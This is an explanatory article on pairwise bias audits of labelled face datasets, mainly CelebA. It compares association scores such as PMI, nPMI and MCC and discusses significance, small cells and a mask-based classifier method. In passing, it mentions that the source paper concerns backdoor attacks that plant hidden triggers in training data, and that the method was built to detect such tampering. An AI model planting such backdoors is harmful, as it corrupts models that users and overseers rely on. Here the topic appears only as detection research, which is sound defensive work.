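# Finding candidate biases in labelled image datasets by ranking correlated attribute pairs

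## Labelled face datasets and what a pairwise bias audit looks for

A labelled face dataset is a collection of face photographs, each labelled with the attributes it shows from a fixed list, such as glasses, a beard, grey hair or a smile. Computer vision researchers use these datasets to train and test models. The attributes seldom vary independently. In CelebA, the most widely used labelled face dataset, nearly every face with a beard is also labelled "Male", and heavy makeup tends to occur with arched eyebrows. A pairwise bias audit searches for such associations automatically. A program scores every pair of attributes by how strongly they are associated and ranks the pairs by score. A person then reviews the highest-ranked pairs as candidate biases.

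Both examples come from an audit of CelebA by Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*. Most of the paper concerns backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a hidden trigger in a model's training data, but its closing case study applies the same detection method to face attributes. It produces a graph whose nodes are attributes, with a link between two attributes when one predicts the other with a score above 0.8 or below -0.8, on a scale from -1 to 1. The graph links men with several kinds of beard, and makeup with arched eyebrows. It gives only the two names, a direction and a number for each pair. The comparison with familiar stereotypes comes from Huang and colleagues, who also note that what counts as a real bias depends on who is interpreting it. The graph does not show that beards grow mostly on men, while arched eyebrows and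 heavy makeup are both matters of grooming and of what a labeller considers "arched" or "heavy".

### How CelebA became the standard test case

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, built CelebA from CelebFaces, an existing collection of celebrity pictures, to train a neural network that predicts attributes from ordinary, uncropped photographs. According to MMLAB's official description, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, it has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, with 40 yes/no attributes for each image. That makes a little over eight million labels. The standard split assigns people, rather than individual images, to training, validation or test, so no celebrity appears in both the training and test sets.

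CelebA's labels came from "a professional labeling company", and little else is publicly known about how they were made. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, point out that the dataset's creators published neither a description of the procedure nor an estimate of its accuracy. When Wu, Bezold and colleagues checked the labels themselves, they found error rates of about 40% or higher for some values. There is also no public criterion for how much stubble counts as a beard. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, treat "Male" as a category that someone assigned from visual appearance, not as biological sex or the person's own gender identity. They observe that the documentation says little about who assigned it or how they settled unclear cases. The label is more accurately called "perceived gender". Other attributes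 depend on the labeller's taste. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field, classes "black hair" as more objective and "attractive" and "big nose" as highly subjective, and calls "double chin" potentially offensive.

Researchers adopted CelebA anyway, first because of its size. Among the alternatives, *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018) lists Labeled Faces in the Wild, with 13,233 images, and PubFig, with 58,797 images of only 200 people. Wu and colleagues quote an earlier judgement that no attribute dataset before CelebA and its smaller companion was large enough to train deep networks effectively. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, give size and easy availability as part of the reason bias researchers keep using CelebA. Convention is another reason. The usual test is to train a model to recognise blond hair and then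 compare its accuracy on men and women. According to Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, one influential paper on robust training popularised this setting and many later works adopted it. Researchers who test a new method for removing bias on CelebA can therefore compare it with older results.

CelebA is still heavily used in 2026, often by researchers who have no particular interest in faces but want images in which known attributes are correlated. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that remove a chosen concept from a model's internal representation of an image, uses CelebA to check what else these methods damage. *MANCE* (2026) tests another such method and lists the attributes least and most correlated with each attribute it targets. The five attributes least correlated with "Smiling" all have a correlation of 0.02 or less, while the fifth least correlated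 with "Male" is already at 0.10, which gives some idea of how widely perceived gender is correlated with the other labels. *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026) sets a correlation deliberately, drawing a sample in which men make up 60% of the brown-haired faces and 10% of the blond ones.

Iofinova and colleagues call CelebA an imperfect proxy for real-world photographs because its subjects are skewed in age, skin colour, makeup, hairstyle and general presentation. Of the training images, 78% are labelled "Young" and 47% "Wearing Lipstick". An association in CelebA may therefore reflect celebrity photography more than people in general.

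### Counting a pair

Everything the labels contain about one attribute pair fits into a table with two rows and two columns. Each image falls into exactly one of four cells, according to whether it has both attributes, only one of them, or neither. For beards and perceived gender, the 162,770 training images divide as follows. (CelebA records the absence of a beard, under the name "No Beard", so a face counts as bearded here when it lacks that label.)

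| | Male | Not male | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beard | about 26,900 | fewer than 150 | 26,991 |
| No beard | about 41,300 | about 94,400 | 135,779 |
| All | 68,261 | 94,509 | 162,770 |

The totals in the margins follow from the counts in *SwordBench*. To fill in the inner cells, we also need a figure from another paper. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) reports that 70% of the images with "No Beard" show women, to the nearest percentage point. If every woman in the training set were beardless, women would make up 69.6% of its "No Beard" images. For that share to round to 70%, at most about 140 of the women can be bearded, assuming the figure for the whole dataset also holds for the training set.

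The base rate of an attribute is the share of all images that have it. In CelebA it is 16.6% for beards and 41.9% for "Male". The conditional probability P(b|a) is the share of images with attribute a that also have attribute b. More than 99% of bearded faces are male, so P(male|beard) is above 0.99, but P(beard|male) is only about 0.39 because most men in the dataset are clean-shaven. Since one attribute can predict another much better than the reverse, some audits score directed pairs, measuring separately how well each attribute predicts the other.

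The table for makeup and gender also has a nearly empty cell. Practically all faces labelled "Heavy Makeup" are female, and *Bias Mimicking* (2022) counts only 9 test images of men with that label. On inspection, 4 of the 9 could not be confirmed as heavy makeup. Such a small cell produces a very high association, but it also leaves almost no images for testing how a model treats the people in it.

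A conditional probability can mislead unless it is compared with the base rate. *E-TCAV* (2026), which tests a method for explaining what concepts a model uses, notes as an example of a known confounder in CelebA that about 99.35% of blond people wear no necktie. But 92.7% of all the training images show no necktie either, so the figure is less than seven percentage points above the base rate. The difference looks much larger when measured by who does wear one, since neckties are about eleven times rarer on blond people than in the dataset as a whole.

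The same problem can affect a whole ranking. *SwordBench* lists, for each attribute, the other attribute that most often accompanies it. For 22 of the 40 attributes, that is "No Beard", largely because 83.4% of all images have that label. One of the 22 is "Bags Under Eyes", with a conditional probability of 72.8%. This is below the base rate, so people with bags under their eyes are more likely than average to have a beard. "Heavy Makeup" and "Arched Eyebrows" are also paired with "No Beard", at 99.9% and 96.0%, so an auditor who used only this list would miss the link between heavy makeup and arched eyebrows.

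A pairwise bias audit measures how far the co-occurrence of two attributes (the number of images that have both) departs from what their base rates would produce by chance. "Heavy Makeup" has a base rate of 38.4% and "Arched Eyebrows" one of 26.6%. If they were unrelated, about 10.2% of the training images, or some 16,600, would have both. An association score expresses the gap between the expected and actual counts as a single number. There are several ways to calculate one, and they do not always agree.

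Forty attributes form 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs, or 1,560 directed pairs. A computer can fill in all the tables in moments, but a person might need five minutes to read one table and look at some of the pictures behind its four cells. At that rate, the undirected pairs alone would take 65 hours. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of attributes, so PubFig's 73 attributes form 2,628 pairs. Auditors therefore rank the pairs and look at only the top few dozen.

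### What "bias" refers to

The word covers at least three different things in this literature, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

One is a skew in the labels, or dataset correlation. Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2022) survey this kind of bias in *Representation Bias in Data*, treating it as a feature of a dataset regardless of how the data is later used. They argue that data scientists mostly work with "found data", whose collection they did not control, and that such data is most likely a biased sample. CelebA, whose pictures come from the internet, fits this description. Park and He list several possible sources of its associations, including the choice of images, the attribute definitions and the annotators' habits, and say that their analysis cannot separate these.

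Another is model reliance, where a trained model uses features of one attribute to predict a different one. A skew in the labels makes this more likely but does not guarantee it. Blond hair and wavy hair have similar correlations with "Male", yet Serianni and colleagues found that models attend to different parts of the face for each. It is also not obvious that a model should ignore every correlation. Iofinova and colleagues consider it reasonable for a model to predict earrings more often for women than for men, and reserve the term "algorithmic bias" for cases in which a model amplifies a bias already in its training data.

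Skewed labels can also lead to harm when a model is used to make decisions about people. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) illustrates this with a made-up hiring case, adding two invented attributes, "Qualified" and "Should be Hired", to CelebA's images. The fictional hiring manager strongly favors applicants who look like fashion models, defined as either wearing both heavy makeup and lipstick or being labelled "Attractive". If a company trained a screening model on this manager's past decisions, the model could learn to treat makeup, or female features in general, as a sign of a good candidate, because almost no man in the dataset has heavy makeup. It would then turn down a qualified man, and perhaps also a qualified woman who wears no makeup.

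The route is plausible, but most of it lies outside the dataset, because someone has to train a model for a purpose and someone has to act on its output. CelebA does not come with a task of its own, and *SwordBench* mentions its lack of high-stakes uses as a limitation. Park and He, who traced the "Attractive" label from the annotations into trained models, also state that the patterns they found do not alone establish psychological harm. A pair at the top of an audit's list is evidence of a skew in the labels. If the ranking comes from a trained classifier, the pair may also hint that the model relies on the correlation, but neither finding shows that anyone is harmed.

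### The steps of an audit

In order, an audit runs like this:

1. Take the labels, as a table with one row per image and one column per attribute.
2. Compute a score for every pair, either from the four cell counts or, as Huang and colleagues did, with the help of a classifier trained on the images.
3. Sort the pairs by score and keep those above a threshold, or simply the first few dozen.
4. Have a person examine the pairs that remain and decide which of them are biases.

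The appeal of a pairwise audit was that human judgment comes last. *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier* (Li and Xu, 2021) describes the older procedure, in which experts first guessed at a likely bias, usually a legally protected attribute such as age or gender. They then collected test images, labelled them for that attribute, and examined the model's predictions. This was expensive and could only confirm or refute existing suspicions. Li and Xu give two examples of attributes that people tend to overlook, hair length and the presence of children in the picture, both of which can correlate with gender. Many methods for removing bias also require the user to specify which attribute to correct for, so they leave unidentified biases in the model.

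Li and Xu used an image generator to search for changes that affect a classifier's predictions, without attribute labels for the unknown bias. Ranking labelled pairs is a more modest approach to the same problem. The auditor doesn't have to guess which pair matters, but someone must already have chosen which attributes to label. CelebA's forty attributes don't include hair length, so ranking its pairs cannot identify hair length as a candidate bias.

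## Scoring and ranking attribute pairs from label counts

The common association scores all use the base rates, P(a) and P(b), and the share of images that have both attributes, P(a,b). They combine these quantities differently, so the same labels can produce very different rankings.

### Six common scores

The simplest score is the conditional probability P(b|a), which equals P(a,b) / P(a). *Partition-and-Debias* (Li, Vo and Nakayama, 2023) calls it the "bias ratio" and charts it for every attribute in CelebA. The paper counts an attribute as a possible bias for a target attribute when most images with one value of the target have it and most images with the other value lack it. In CelebA, for example, most young faces are female and most old faces are male. "Attractive" and "Wearing Lipstick" are also common among young faces and uncommon among old ones, and 43.75% of young faces are female,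 attractive and wearing lipstick. The paper concludes that most of the dataset's attributes are biased.

That conclusion depends partly on the test. *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* (Zhang, Bieri and Günther, 2024) lists the base rates of all 40 attributes in the training images. "Attractive" applies to 51.4% of the images and "Wearing Lipstick" to 47.0%. When a base rate is this close to one half, even a slight association can make the attribute the majority on one side and the minority on the other. "Bald" applies to only 2.3% and could hardly ever be the majority on either side, however strong its associations.

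Subtracting P(b|not a) from P(b|a) gives a score that is zero whenever the two attributes are unrelated, whatever their base rates. The score is also easy to explain as a gap in percentage points, but it is still small when b is rare, even if the two are strongly related. Almost every bald face in CelebA is male, but only about 5.5% of male faces are bald, so the gap is about 5.5 points.

Lift is the observed co-occurrence divided by the co-occurrence expected by chance, P(a,b) / (P(a) × P(b)). It equals 1 for unrelated attributes and is the same in both directions. Its maximum is much higher for rare attributes. If two attributes always occur together, their lift is 50 when each occurs in 2% of images, but only 2 when each occurs in half of them. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the natural logarithm of lift, so it produces the same ranking but equals 0 for unrelated attributes. Linguists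 have used it since 1990 to find associated words, such as "doctor" and "nurse".

Normalized PMI (nPMI), which Bouma proposed in 2009, divides PMI by −ln P(a,b). In the example above, the rare pair has a PMI of 3.91 and the common pair has a PMI of 0.69. Dividing each by its own maximum gives both an nPMI of 1. *Assessing Demographic Bias Transfer from Dataset to Model* (2022) interprets an nPMI of 1 as total correlation, 0 as no correlation, and −1 as inverse correlation.

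The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary Pearson correlation with "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0:

MCC = [P(a,b) − P(a)P(b)] / √[P(a)(1 − P(a)) P(b)(1 − P(b))]

The numerator of MCC is the difference between how often the two attributes occur together and how often they would by chance. The denominator adjusts for how much each attribute varies. MCC reaches 1 only if the two attributes mark exactly the same images.

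The table below scores five CelebA attributes against perceived gender. The scores are calculated from the base rates in Zhang and colleagues and the share of women that *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* gives for each attribute. Both sources round their figures, so small differences in the table are not meaningful. The conditional probability and the difference are for gender given the attribute.

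| Pair | Base rate | Conditional probability | Difference | Lift | PMI | nPMI | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beard, male | 16.6% | over 0.99 | 0.69 | 2.4 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Bald, male | 2.3% | over 0.99 | 0.59 | 2.4 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Lipstick, female | 47.0% | 0.99 | 0.77 | 1.7 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Rosy cheeks, female | 6.5% | 0.98 | 0.43 | 1.7 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
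| Smiling, female | 48.0% | 0.65 | 0.13 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Lift and PMI rank beards and baldness equally, even though beards are seven times as common, because almost everyone with either is male. Lipstick ranks below both on PMI but first on the difference, nPMI and MCC. Baldness and rosy cheeks are in opposite orders on nPMI and MCC. All of these orders are valid, because the scores measure different things. PMI measures how much more likely one label becomes given the other, even if very few images are involved. MCC measures how well either label could substitute for the other across the whole dataset.

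### The beard pair and the direction of a score

The scores for beards use the figure from *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* that women make up 70% of the "No Beard" images. The paper does not specify which part of the dataset it counted, so using this figure assumes that it holds for the training images. The paper also reports the share of women as 0.0 for goatees, moustaches, sideburns and "5 o'Clock Shadow", which supports the conclusion that the dataset has almost no bearded women.

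A modest mismatch would make little difference. If the share of women among beardless training images were really 69%, about 97% of bearded faces would still be male, 38% of men would have beards, and MCC would be 0.50 instead of 0.52.

The two conditional probabilities are easy to confuse when only a correlation is reported. In *Beyond Identity*, a study of what information face recognition systems store about a face, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) checked their labels by plotting the strongest Pearson correlations in CelebA. They concluded from the plot that most male faces have a beard, but about six in ten have the dataset's "No Beard" label. The correct statement is the reverse, that nearly all faces with a beard are male. A Pearson correlation is the same in both directions, so it cannot support either statement over the other.

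For any two-by-two table, MCC is, up to sign, the geometric mean of the differences in the two directions. The difference is 0.69 from beard to gender and 0.39 from gender to beard, which gives √(0.69 × 0.39) ≈ 0.52. The two differences are therefore more informative than their average for a directed audit.

Unequal base rates also limit how high MCC can go. If no woman in the training images had a beard, the coefficient would be only 0.525, because there are far more men than bearded people. The observed value is almost that high, yet an auditor who kept only pairs with an MCC above 0.8 would discard this pair.

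The way the dataset words an attribute matters too. Switching from "Beard" to CelebA's own "No Beard" only changes the sign of MCC, from 0.52 to −0.52. But nPMI describes a single cell of the table, and its size changes with the cell:

| Cell | nPMI |
|---|---|
| Beard, male | 0.48 |
| No beard, female | 0.33 |
| No beard, male | −0.23 |
| Beard, female | −0.67 or lower |

An audit that runs nPMI on CelebA's labels as supplied finds only the value for "No Beard" and "Male", −0.23, which is rather unremarkable for one of the clearest associations in the dataset. An auditor can avoid this by scoring all four cells of every pair's table and keeping the most extreme value.

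### The comparison on Open Images

*Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Aka, Burke and colleagues, 2021) is the foundational comparison of these scores for image labels. It uses Open Images, a collection of millions of varied photographs with nearly 20,000 possible labels. The paper analyses labels predicted by a classifier, so its rankings describe associations in that classifier's output. The same formulas work on labels assigned by people.

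Aka and colleagues fixed two identity labels, "man" and "woman", instead of ranking every pair, and measured how differently each remaining label is associated with the two. For a label such as "bike", they computed its association scores with "woman" and with "man", then subtracted one from the other. They call the result the association gap. Sorting all labels by this gap gives a list of the most gender-skewed labels. They compared the lists produced by ten different scores, including two versions of nPMI.

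For demographic parity, a standard fairness measure, the gap between women and men is P(label|woman) − P(label|man). For PMI, the label's base rate cancels out, so the gap is ln P(label|woman) − ln P(label|man), the logarithm of a ratio. Suppose a classifier gives one label to 1 in 1,000 images of women and 1 in 10,000 images of men. The ratio is 10, but the difference is 0.09 percentage points. If it gives another label to 50% of the women and 30% of the men, the ratio is 1.7 and the difference is 20 percentage points. PMI therefore ranks the rare label first, while demographic parity ranks the common one first.

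The lists therefore differed. PMI² is a variant of PMI that squares the co-occurrence, and the Sørensen-Dice coefficient divides co-occurrence by the sum of the two base rates. The top 100 lists for PMI² and Sørensen-Dice had only 7 labels in common. The next table shows, for five of the scores, how common the top 100 labels were. The last column gives the smallest number of images that any of those labels shared with one of the two identity labels.

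| Score | Images per label, range | Images per label, mean | Smallest co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMI | 15 to 10,551 | 1,021 | 1 |
| Demographic parity | 6,104 to 785,045 | 154,961 | 628 |
| Sørensen-Dice | 2,906 to 562,445 | 67,648 | 139 |
| nPMI, divided by the log of co-occurrence | 34 to 270,748 | 13,869 | 1 |
| nPMI, divided by the log of the label's base rate | 35 to 562,445 | 23,156 | 1 |

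When labels were ranked by demographic parity, the 15 most skewed towards women included "Happiness", "Fashion" and "Beauty", and all but one of the 15 applied to more than 100,000 images. The top 15 by PMI included "Treggings", "Mascara" and "Dido Flip", a hairstyle with 140 images. The top 15 by nPMI also included "Dido Flip", along with more common labels such as "Lipstick", with 8,688 images, and "Long Hair", with 56,832.

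Demographic parity, Sørensen-Dice and the Jaccard index (images with both labels divided by images with either) shared about 70% of their top 100. PMI, PMI² and a log-likelihood ratio shared all of theirs, but this is no evidence that the three confirm one another. As Aka and colleagues define them, the three gaps differ only by constants, and all increase with the number of images a label shares with one identity label divided by the number it shares with the other.

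The Jaccard index of two unrelated attributes also depends on how common they are. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026), a study of attributes in generated faces, calculates a value of 0.111 for two unrelated sets that each contain 20% of the images. The same calculation gives 0.33 for two sets of 50% and 0.01 for two sets of 2%. Ranking pairs by the Jaccard index alone would place many pairs of unrelated common attributes above pairs of strongly associated rare ones.

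Aka and colleagues did not expect PMI to favour rare labels as much as it did. The base rate cancels out of the PMI gap, so the formula should not depend on how common a label is. To test this, they added an invented label to the dataset and varied its count while holding the ratio between the two identity labels constant. Its rank under each score changed roughly as the formulas predicted. The rare labels instead reached the top because of noise. If a label appears in 20 images and only one shows a man, that single image determines the denominator of the ratio, and the ratio can be very large. Labels with thousands of images almost never have such extreme ratios.

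They preferred nPMI because its top 100 included both rare and common labels. They argue that a good score should detect a gender skew equally well for "car" and for the much rarer "Nissan Maxima". One could instead group labels by frequency and set a separate threshold for each group, but would then have to choose and defend every threshold.

Normalization adds common labels to the top of the ranking but does not remove the noisy ones, however. The last column of the table shows that nPMI, like PMI, ranked labels in its top 100 on the basis of a single shared image. The case for nPMI is also weaker for a dataset like CelebA, where label frequencies vary less. In Open Images, the labels in the various top 100 lists ranged from 15 images to 785,045, a factor of about 50,000. CelebA's base rates range from 2.3% to 83.4%, a factor of 36. Aka and colleagues leave open whether nPMI is as useful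 with a small set of labels. They chose it by looking at which labels ranked highest, with no independent list of true biases to check against.

Two formulas in the appendix differ from the usual definitions, which matters to anyone who reuses them. The nPMI formula omits the minus sign in the denominator. Since the logarithm of a probability is negative, the formula as printed makes positive associations negative. Kendall's rank correlation, also included in the comparison, equals MCC for yes/no labels in its usual form, but the appendix counts two images with identical labels as agreeing rather than tied. The result is generally not zero for unrelated labels, so the finding that "Kendall" ranks common labels highly does not carry over to MCC.

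### Comparisons since 2021

Most later comparisons concern facial expression datasets, where the question is whether an emotion label is associated with gender, age or race. In *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023) applied many measures, some borrowed from ecology, to 20 such datasets. They found many of the measures redundant and proposed a smaller set. They also distinguish global measures from local ones. A global measure gives one number for the whole table, such as how strongly gender is related to expression overall. A local measure concerns one combination, such as whether women are overrepresented among happy faces. MCC is global and nPMI is local, so the beard table has one MCC (apart from its sign) and four values of nPMI.

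*Assessing Demographic Bias Transfer from Dataset to Model* uses both levels, scoring each combination with nPMI and summarizing them with normalized mutual information (NMI), which ranges from 0 to 1. More recent work on facial expressions often uses Cramér's V. *Less can be more* (2024) adopts it on the advice of an earlier review of metrics, and *Biased Heritage* (2025) calls it one of the classical measures for this purpose. For two yes/no attributes, Cramér's V is the absolute value of MCC, but it has the advantage of also working for attributes with more than two values, such as age groups.

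In *Faces of Fairness*, Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor (2025) rescaled seven measures, two of them new, to run from 0 (no bias) to 1. Across four expression datasets, they found the most bias with respect to race, and rated AffectNet the most biased overall and Fer2013 the least. They prefer information-theoretic measures to ecological ones, arguing that information-theoretic measures relate more directly to what a model can learn from the data. These studies help in choosing between datasets, but are less useful for deciding which score should order several hundred attribute pairs within one dataset, since a measure can rate whole datasets sensibly and still rank noisy pairs at the top.

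*From Seeds to Semantics* compares two scores across the 21 pairs formed by seven CelebA attributes, using 170,000 generated images. The scores are the NMI of the labels and the Jaccard overlap between the sets of images with the highest-confidence labels, and their correlation is 0.969. But each high-confidence set was chosen to contain about 20% of the images, so differences in base rate, the main source of disagreement on Open Images, could not affect the Jaccard values. NMI also has no sign, so it does not show whether two attributes tend to occur together or separately. For example, "Wearing Lipstick" and "Male" have an NMI of 0.698, among the strongest associations reported, but 93.33% of the images have exactly one of the two labels.

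Plain correlation remains a common choice for CelebA. Park and He computed the Pearson correlation for every pair among 39 attributes, leaving out "Attractive". To cluster the attributes, they converted each correlation into a distance, with 0 for a perfect positive correlation, 0.5 for none and 1 for a perfect negative one. This puts attributes that exclude each other, such as lipstick and "Male", far apart, but a bias audit would rank that pair near the top. An auditor who uses MCC should therefore sort by absolute value or read both ends of the list.

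### Statistical significance in a large dataset

A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce an association at least as strong as the observed one. For two yes/no attributes, the usual test statistic is chi-squared, which equals the number of images times MCC squared. This follows from the formula for Cramér's V in *Biased Heritage*. An association is significant at the conventional 5% level if chi-squared exceeds 3.84. With CelebA's 202,599 images, an MCC of 0.0044 is enough.

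Hair gives a typical case. *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) prints the complete counts for blond and wavy hair:

| | Blond | Not blond | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavy | 13,889 | 50,855 | 64,744 |
| Not wavy | 16,094 | 121,761 | 137,855 |
| All | 29,983 | 172,616 | 202,599 |

Of the blond faces, 46% have wavy hair, compared with 29% of the others. About 9,580 faces would have both attributes by chance, and the actual count is about 4,300 higher. The MCC is only 0.13, so hair colour accounts for less than 2% of the variation in waviness, but chi-squared is about 3,340, hundreds of times the threshold. Even a correlation of 0.02, the largest of the five weakest correlations with "Smiling" in CelebA, would have a chi-squared of 81.

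Filtering by significance therefore removes almost no pairs from the list. It doesn't improve the order either, because when every pair has the same number of images, sorting by chi-squared is the same as sorting by the absolute value of MCC. If some labels are missing, sorting by significance can make the order worse, because a weak association with many labelled images can outrank a strong one with few. It makes more sense to decide beforehand how large an association must be to matter, and to use statistics only to judge how precisely the data determine its size.

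### Small counts

A score's precision depends mainly on the smallest cell of the table. The test-set cell for men with heavy makeup contains 9 images. If the images were independent draws, a 95% interval for the average count in samples of the same size would run from about 4 to 17. For a cell with one image, it would run from 0.03 to 5.6, a factor of roughly 200. A second image in such a cell doubles the lift and adds 0.69 to PMI, nearly as much as the PMI of beards and "Male".

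The simplest protection is a minimum count. Terhörst and colleagues used one for Labeled Faces in the Wild, which they studied alongside the larger CelebA. Its labels came from a classifier's scores, and they discarded the uncertain ones, just over half of the total. That left 15 attributes with fewer than 100 positive or fewer than 100 negative images. "Round Face", for example, had only 9 positive images for training and 3 for testing. They kept these attributes in their tables but printed the results in grey.

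A fixed minimum hides nearly empty cells, which may be what the auditor is looking for. Beards, for example, predict "Male" so well because of the lack of bearded women. The auditor can instead calculate an interval for each score and rank pairs by the end nearer to zero. A pair whose score depends on one image then drops down the list, but the beard pair hardly moves because the expected count of bearded women is more than 15,000.

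An overrepresented pair seldom has this problem in CelebA's training images. Even the two rarest attributes there, "Bald" and "Mustache", would occur together in about 150 images by chance, compared with about 19 of the 19,962 test images. The intervals matter more in audits of small datasets or of datasets with thousands of labels.

### Repeated photographs of the same people

These calculations all treat each image as a separate observation, but CelebA's images show only 10,177 people, so each person appears about 20 times on average. A person's perceived gender is normally the same in every picture, and their hair colour and whether they have a beard often are too. Nine photographs of one performer in stage makeup are closer to one independent observation than to nine.

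A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective sample size as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of images, m is the number of images per person, and ρ measures how alike the images of one person are. The effective sample size falls from the full 202,599 images when ρ is 0, meaning that images of one person are no more alike than images of different people, to 10,177, the number of people, when ρ is 1, meaning that each person's images are identical in the relevant respects. It is about 19,400 when ρ is 0.5. When testing for an association between two attributes, ρ is roughly the product of the ρ values for each attribute. The effective sample is therefore smaller for gender and beards than for gender and smiling, since the same person smiles in some pictures and not in others.

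Significance is still a poor filter under the strictest assumption, which counts each of the 10,177 people as one independent observation. The significance threshold for MCC rises from 0.0044 to about 0.02, but even the weak association between blond and wavy hair has a chi-squared of 168. The correction matters more for rare combinations, where all the images in a cell can come from a few people with many photos. A practical way to allow for this is to resample people instead of images. Each round involves drawing 10,177 people at random with replacement, including all their images, and recomputing every score. After several hundred rounds, a pair whose rank varies widely between draws is one whose position depends on a handful of people.

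### Testing hundreds of pairs at once

With 780 pairs and a 5% significance level, a dataset with no associations would be expected to produce 39 significant results by chance. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of pairs. In CelebA this raises the threshold for MCC to about 0.009 if all images are treated as independent, or about 0.04 if the sample size is the number of people instead of images. Both thresholds are far below the values at the top of the list.

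Sorting also tends to put pairs first whose scores are inflated by chance. If 780 pairs were all unrelated, the largest MCC among them would typically be about 3.4 standard errors from zero. That is less than 0.01 with CelebA's full number of images, but about 0.11 with 1,000 images, which is as large as many real associations between face attributes. Chance has a much larger effect on a PMI ranking over thousands of rare labels, as the single-image ratios in Open Images show.

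The usual remedy is to rank the pairs on one half of the data and re-estimate the top pairs' scores on the other half. The second estimates were not used to choose the pairs, so the sorting does not inflate them. In CelebA, the halves should be divided by person, as the official training and test sets are. Each estimate then uses only half the sample, which is still ample for common attributes in CelebA, but a cell with 9 images is left with four or five in each half.

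## Ranking attributes by the images a classifier finds easiest

Scores based on label counts ignore the images themselves. Huang and colleagues used the images by training classifiers on them. They originally designed this method to detect tampered training images, reasoning that neural networks tend to learn easy correlations first. If a classifier can label an image from only a tiny part of it, it may be using a shortcut, and an attribute that is unusually common among such images may be that shortcut.

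### Finding the smallest sufficient part of an image

Huang and colleagues describe the setup in the paper's appendix. A single ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network for image recognition, converts each image into a set of features, and 40 classifiers, one per attribute, make their predictions from those shared features. They trained the whole model for 10 passes through the data.

They then searched for a mask for each image and each classifier. A mask gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. A pixel with the value 1 stays as it is, a pixel with the value 0 takes on a random colour, and anything in between is a blend of the two. The search looks for the mask m that makes the following total as small as possible:

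‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + β TV(m), where x′ = x·m + δ·(1 − m)

Here x is the original image, x′ is the masked one, f is the classifier's output before conversion to a probability, and δ is the random colour.

The first term is the difference between the classifier's outputs for the original and the masked image, so it penalises masks that change the prediction. The second is the sum of the mask values, so it penalises keeping pixels. Ten pixels kept in full add the same penalty as twenty kept at half strength. The third term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, which favours connected patches over scattered dots. The weights α and β balance the terms. For the faces, Huang and colleagues used α = 0.001 and β = 1,000, and adjusted each mask for 300 steps.

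The random colour keeps the search from discarding dark pixels that the classifier uses. In a simpler version that paints removed pixels black, a dark pixel looks much the same whether or not the mask keeps it, so the search discards it to reduce the second term. Drawing a new random colour at every step penalises removing dark pixels as much as removing bright ones.

The search does not use the labels. It preserves the classifier's output whether or not it is correct, so a misclassified face can also have a small mask. The search also takes a lot of computation, since forty masks for each of 162,770 training images come to 6.5 million masks and nearly two billion adjustment steps.

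Anyone repeating the face study should check the settings, because running the usage example from the official repository, *Code for ICLR 2023 Paper "Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image"*, unchanged on CelebA would not reproduce it. The example uses β = 10, α = 0.01 (named "gamma" there) and 100 steps, whereas the face study used β = 1,000. Huang and colleagues tested how sensitive the method is to β only on tampered images, and only up to 100.

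### From mask sizes to a score

For each attribute i, Huang and colleagues kept the 0.5% of training images with the smallest masks, or about 814 images. They then compared how common every other attribute j was in this easy subset and in the full training set:

s(j,i) = (P_ij − P_j) / max(P_j, 1 − P_j)

P_ij is the share of images in the easy subset for i that have attribute j, and P_j is the base rate of j. For example, suppose 700 of the 814 easiest images for the gender classifier showed blond hair. That is 86.0%, against a base rate of 14.9%, so the score would be (0.860 − 0.149) / 0.851, or about 0.84.

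Blond hair and heavy makeup had the two highest scores for gender. Brown hair and black hair had negative scores. The full graph includes only scores above 0.8 or below −0.8.

The negative scores for brown and black hair do not show that gender is hard to predict for people with those hair colours, although Huang and colleagues interpret them that way. The training set has about 24,000 blond faces, so even if all 814 easy images were blond, 29 out of 30 blond faces would also be outside the subset. Being outside it only means that other images had smaller masks, and the classifier may still be right about nearly everyone with black hair. The three hair results are also largely one result. As Huang and colleagues note, blond hair excludes the other hair colours, so a subset full of blond faces has little room for brown or black hair.

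### What a link means

The easy subset contains the images with the smallest masks, whether or not they have attribute i. So s(j,i) is close to a rescaled version of the conditional probability P(j|i) only if nearly all of the easy images have i and are otherwise typical of images that do.

The score can have the opposite sign from the correlation in the labels. CelebA records gender as the attribute "Male", and s(Heavy Makeup, Male) is positive even though the MCC between the two attributes' labels is about −0.67. The score is positive because the gender classifier's easiest images presumably show mostly women, many of them wearing makeup. The sign of s(j, i) depends on whether attribute j is more or less common than usual among the images that the classifier for attribute i finds easiest, not on whether j tends to occur with the presence or the absence of i.

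Attribute j can score high without carrying any information about i. Suppose the 814 easiest images for gender were half men and half women, and everyone in them was smiling. "Smiling" would score 1, the maximum, but it wouldn't help tell the men from the women in that subset. Smiling faces might be easier to classify because they are better lit or turned towards the camera.

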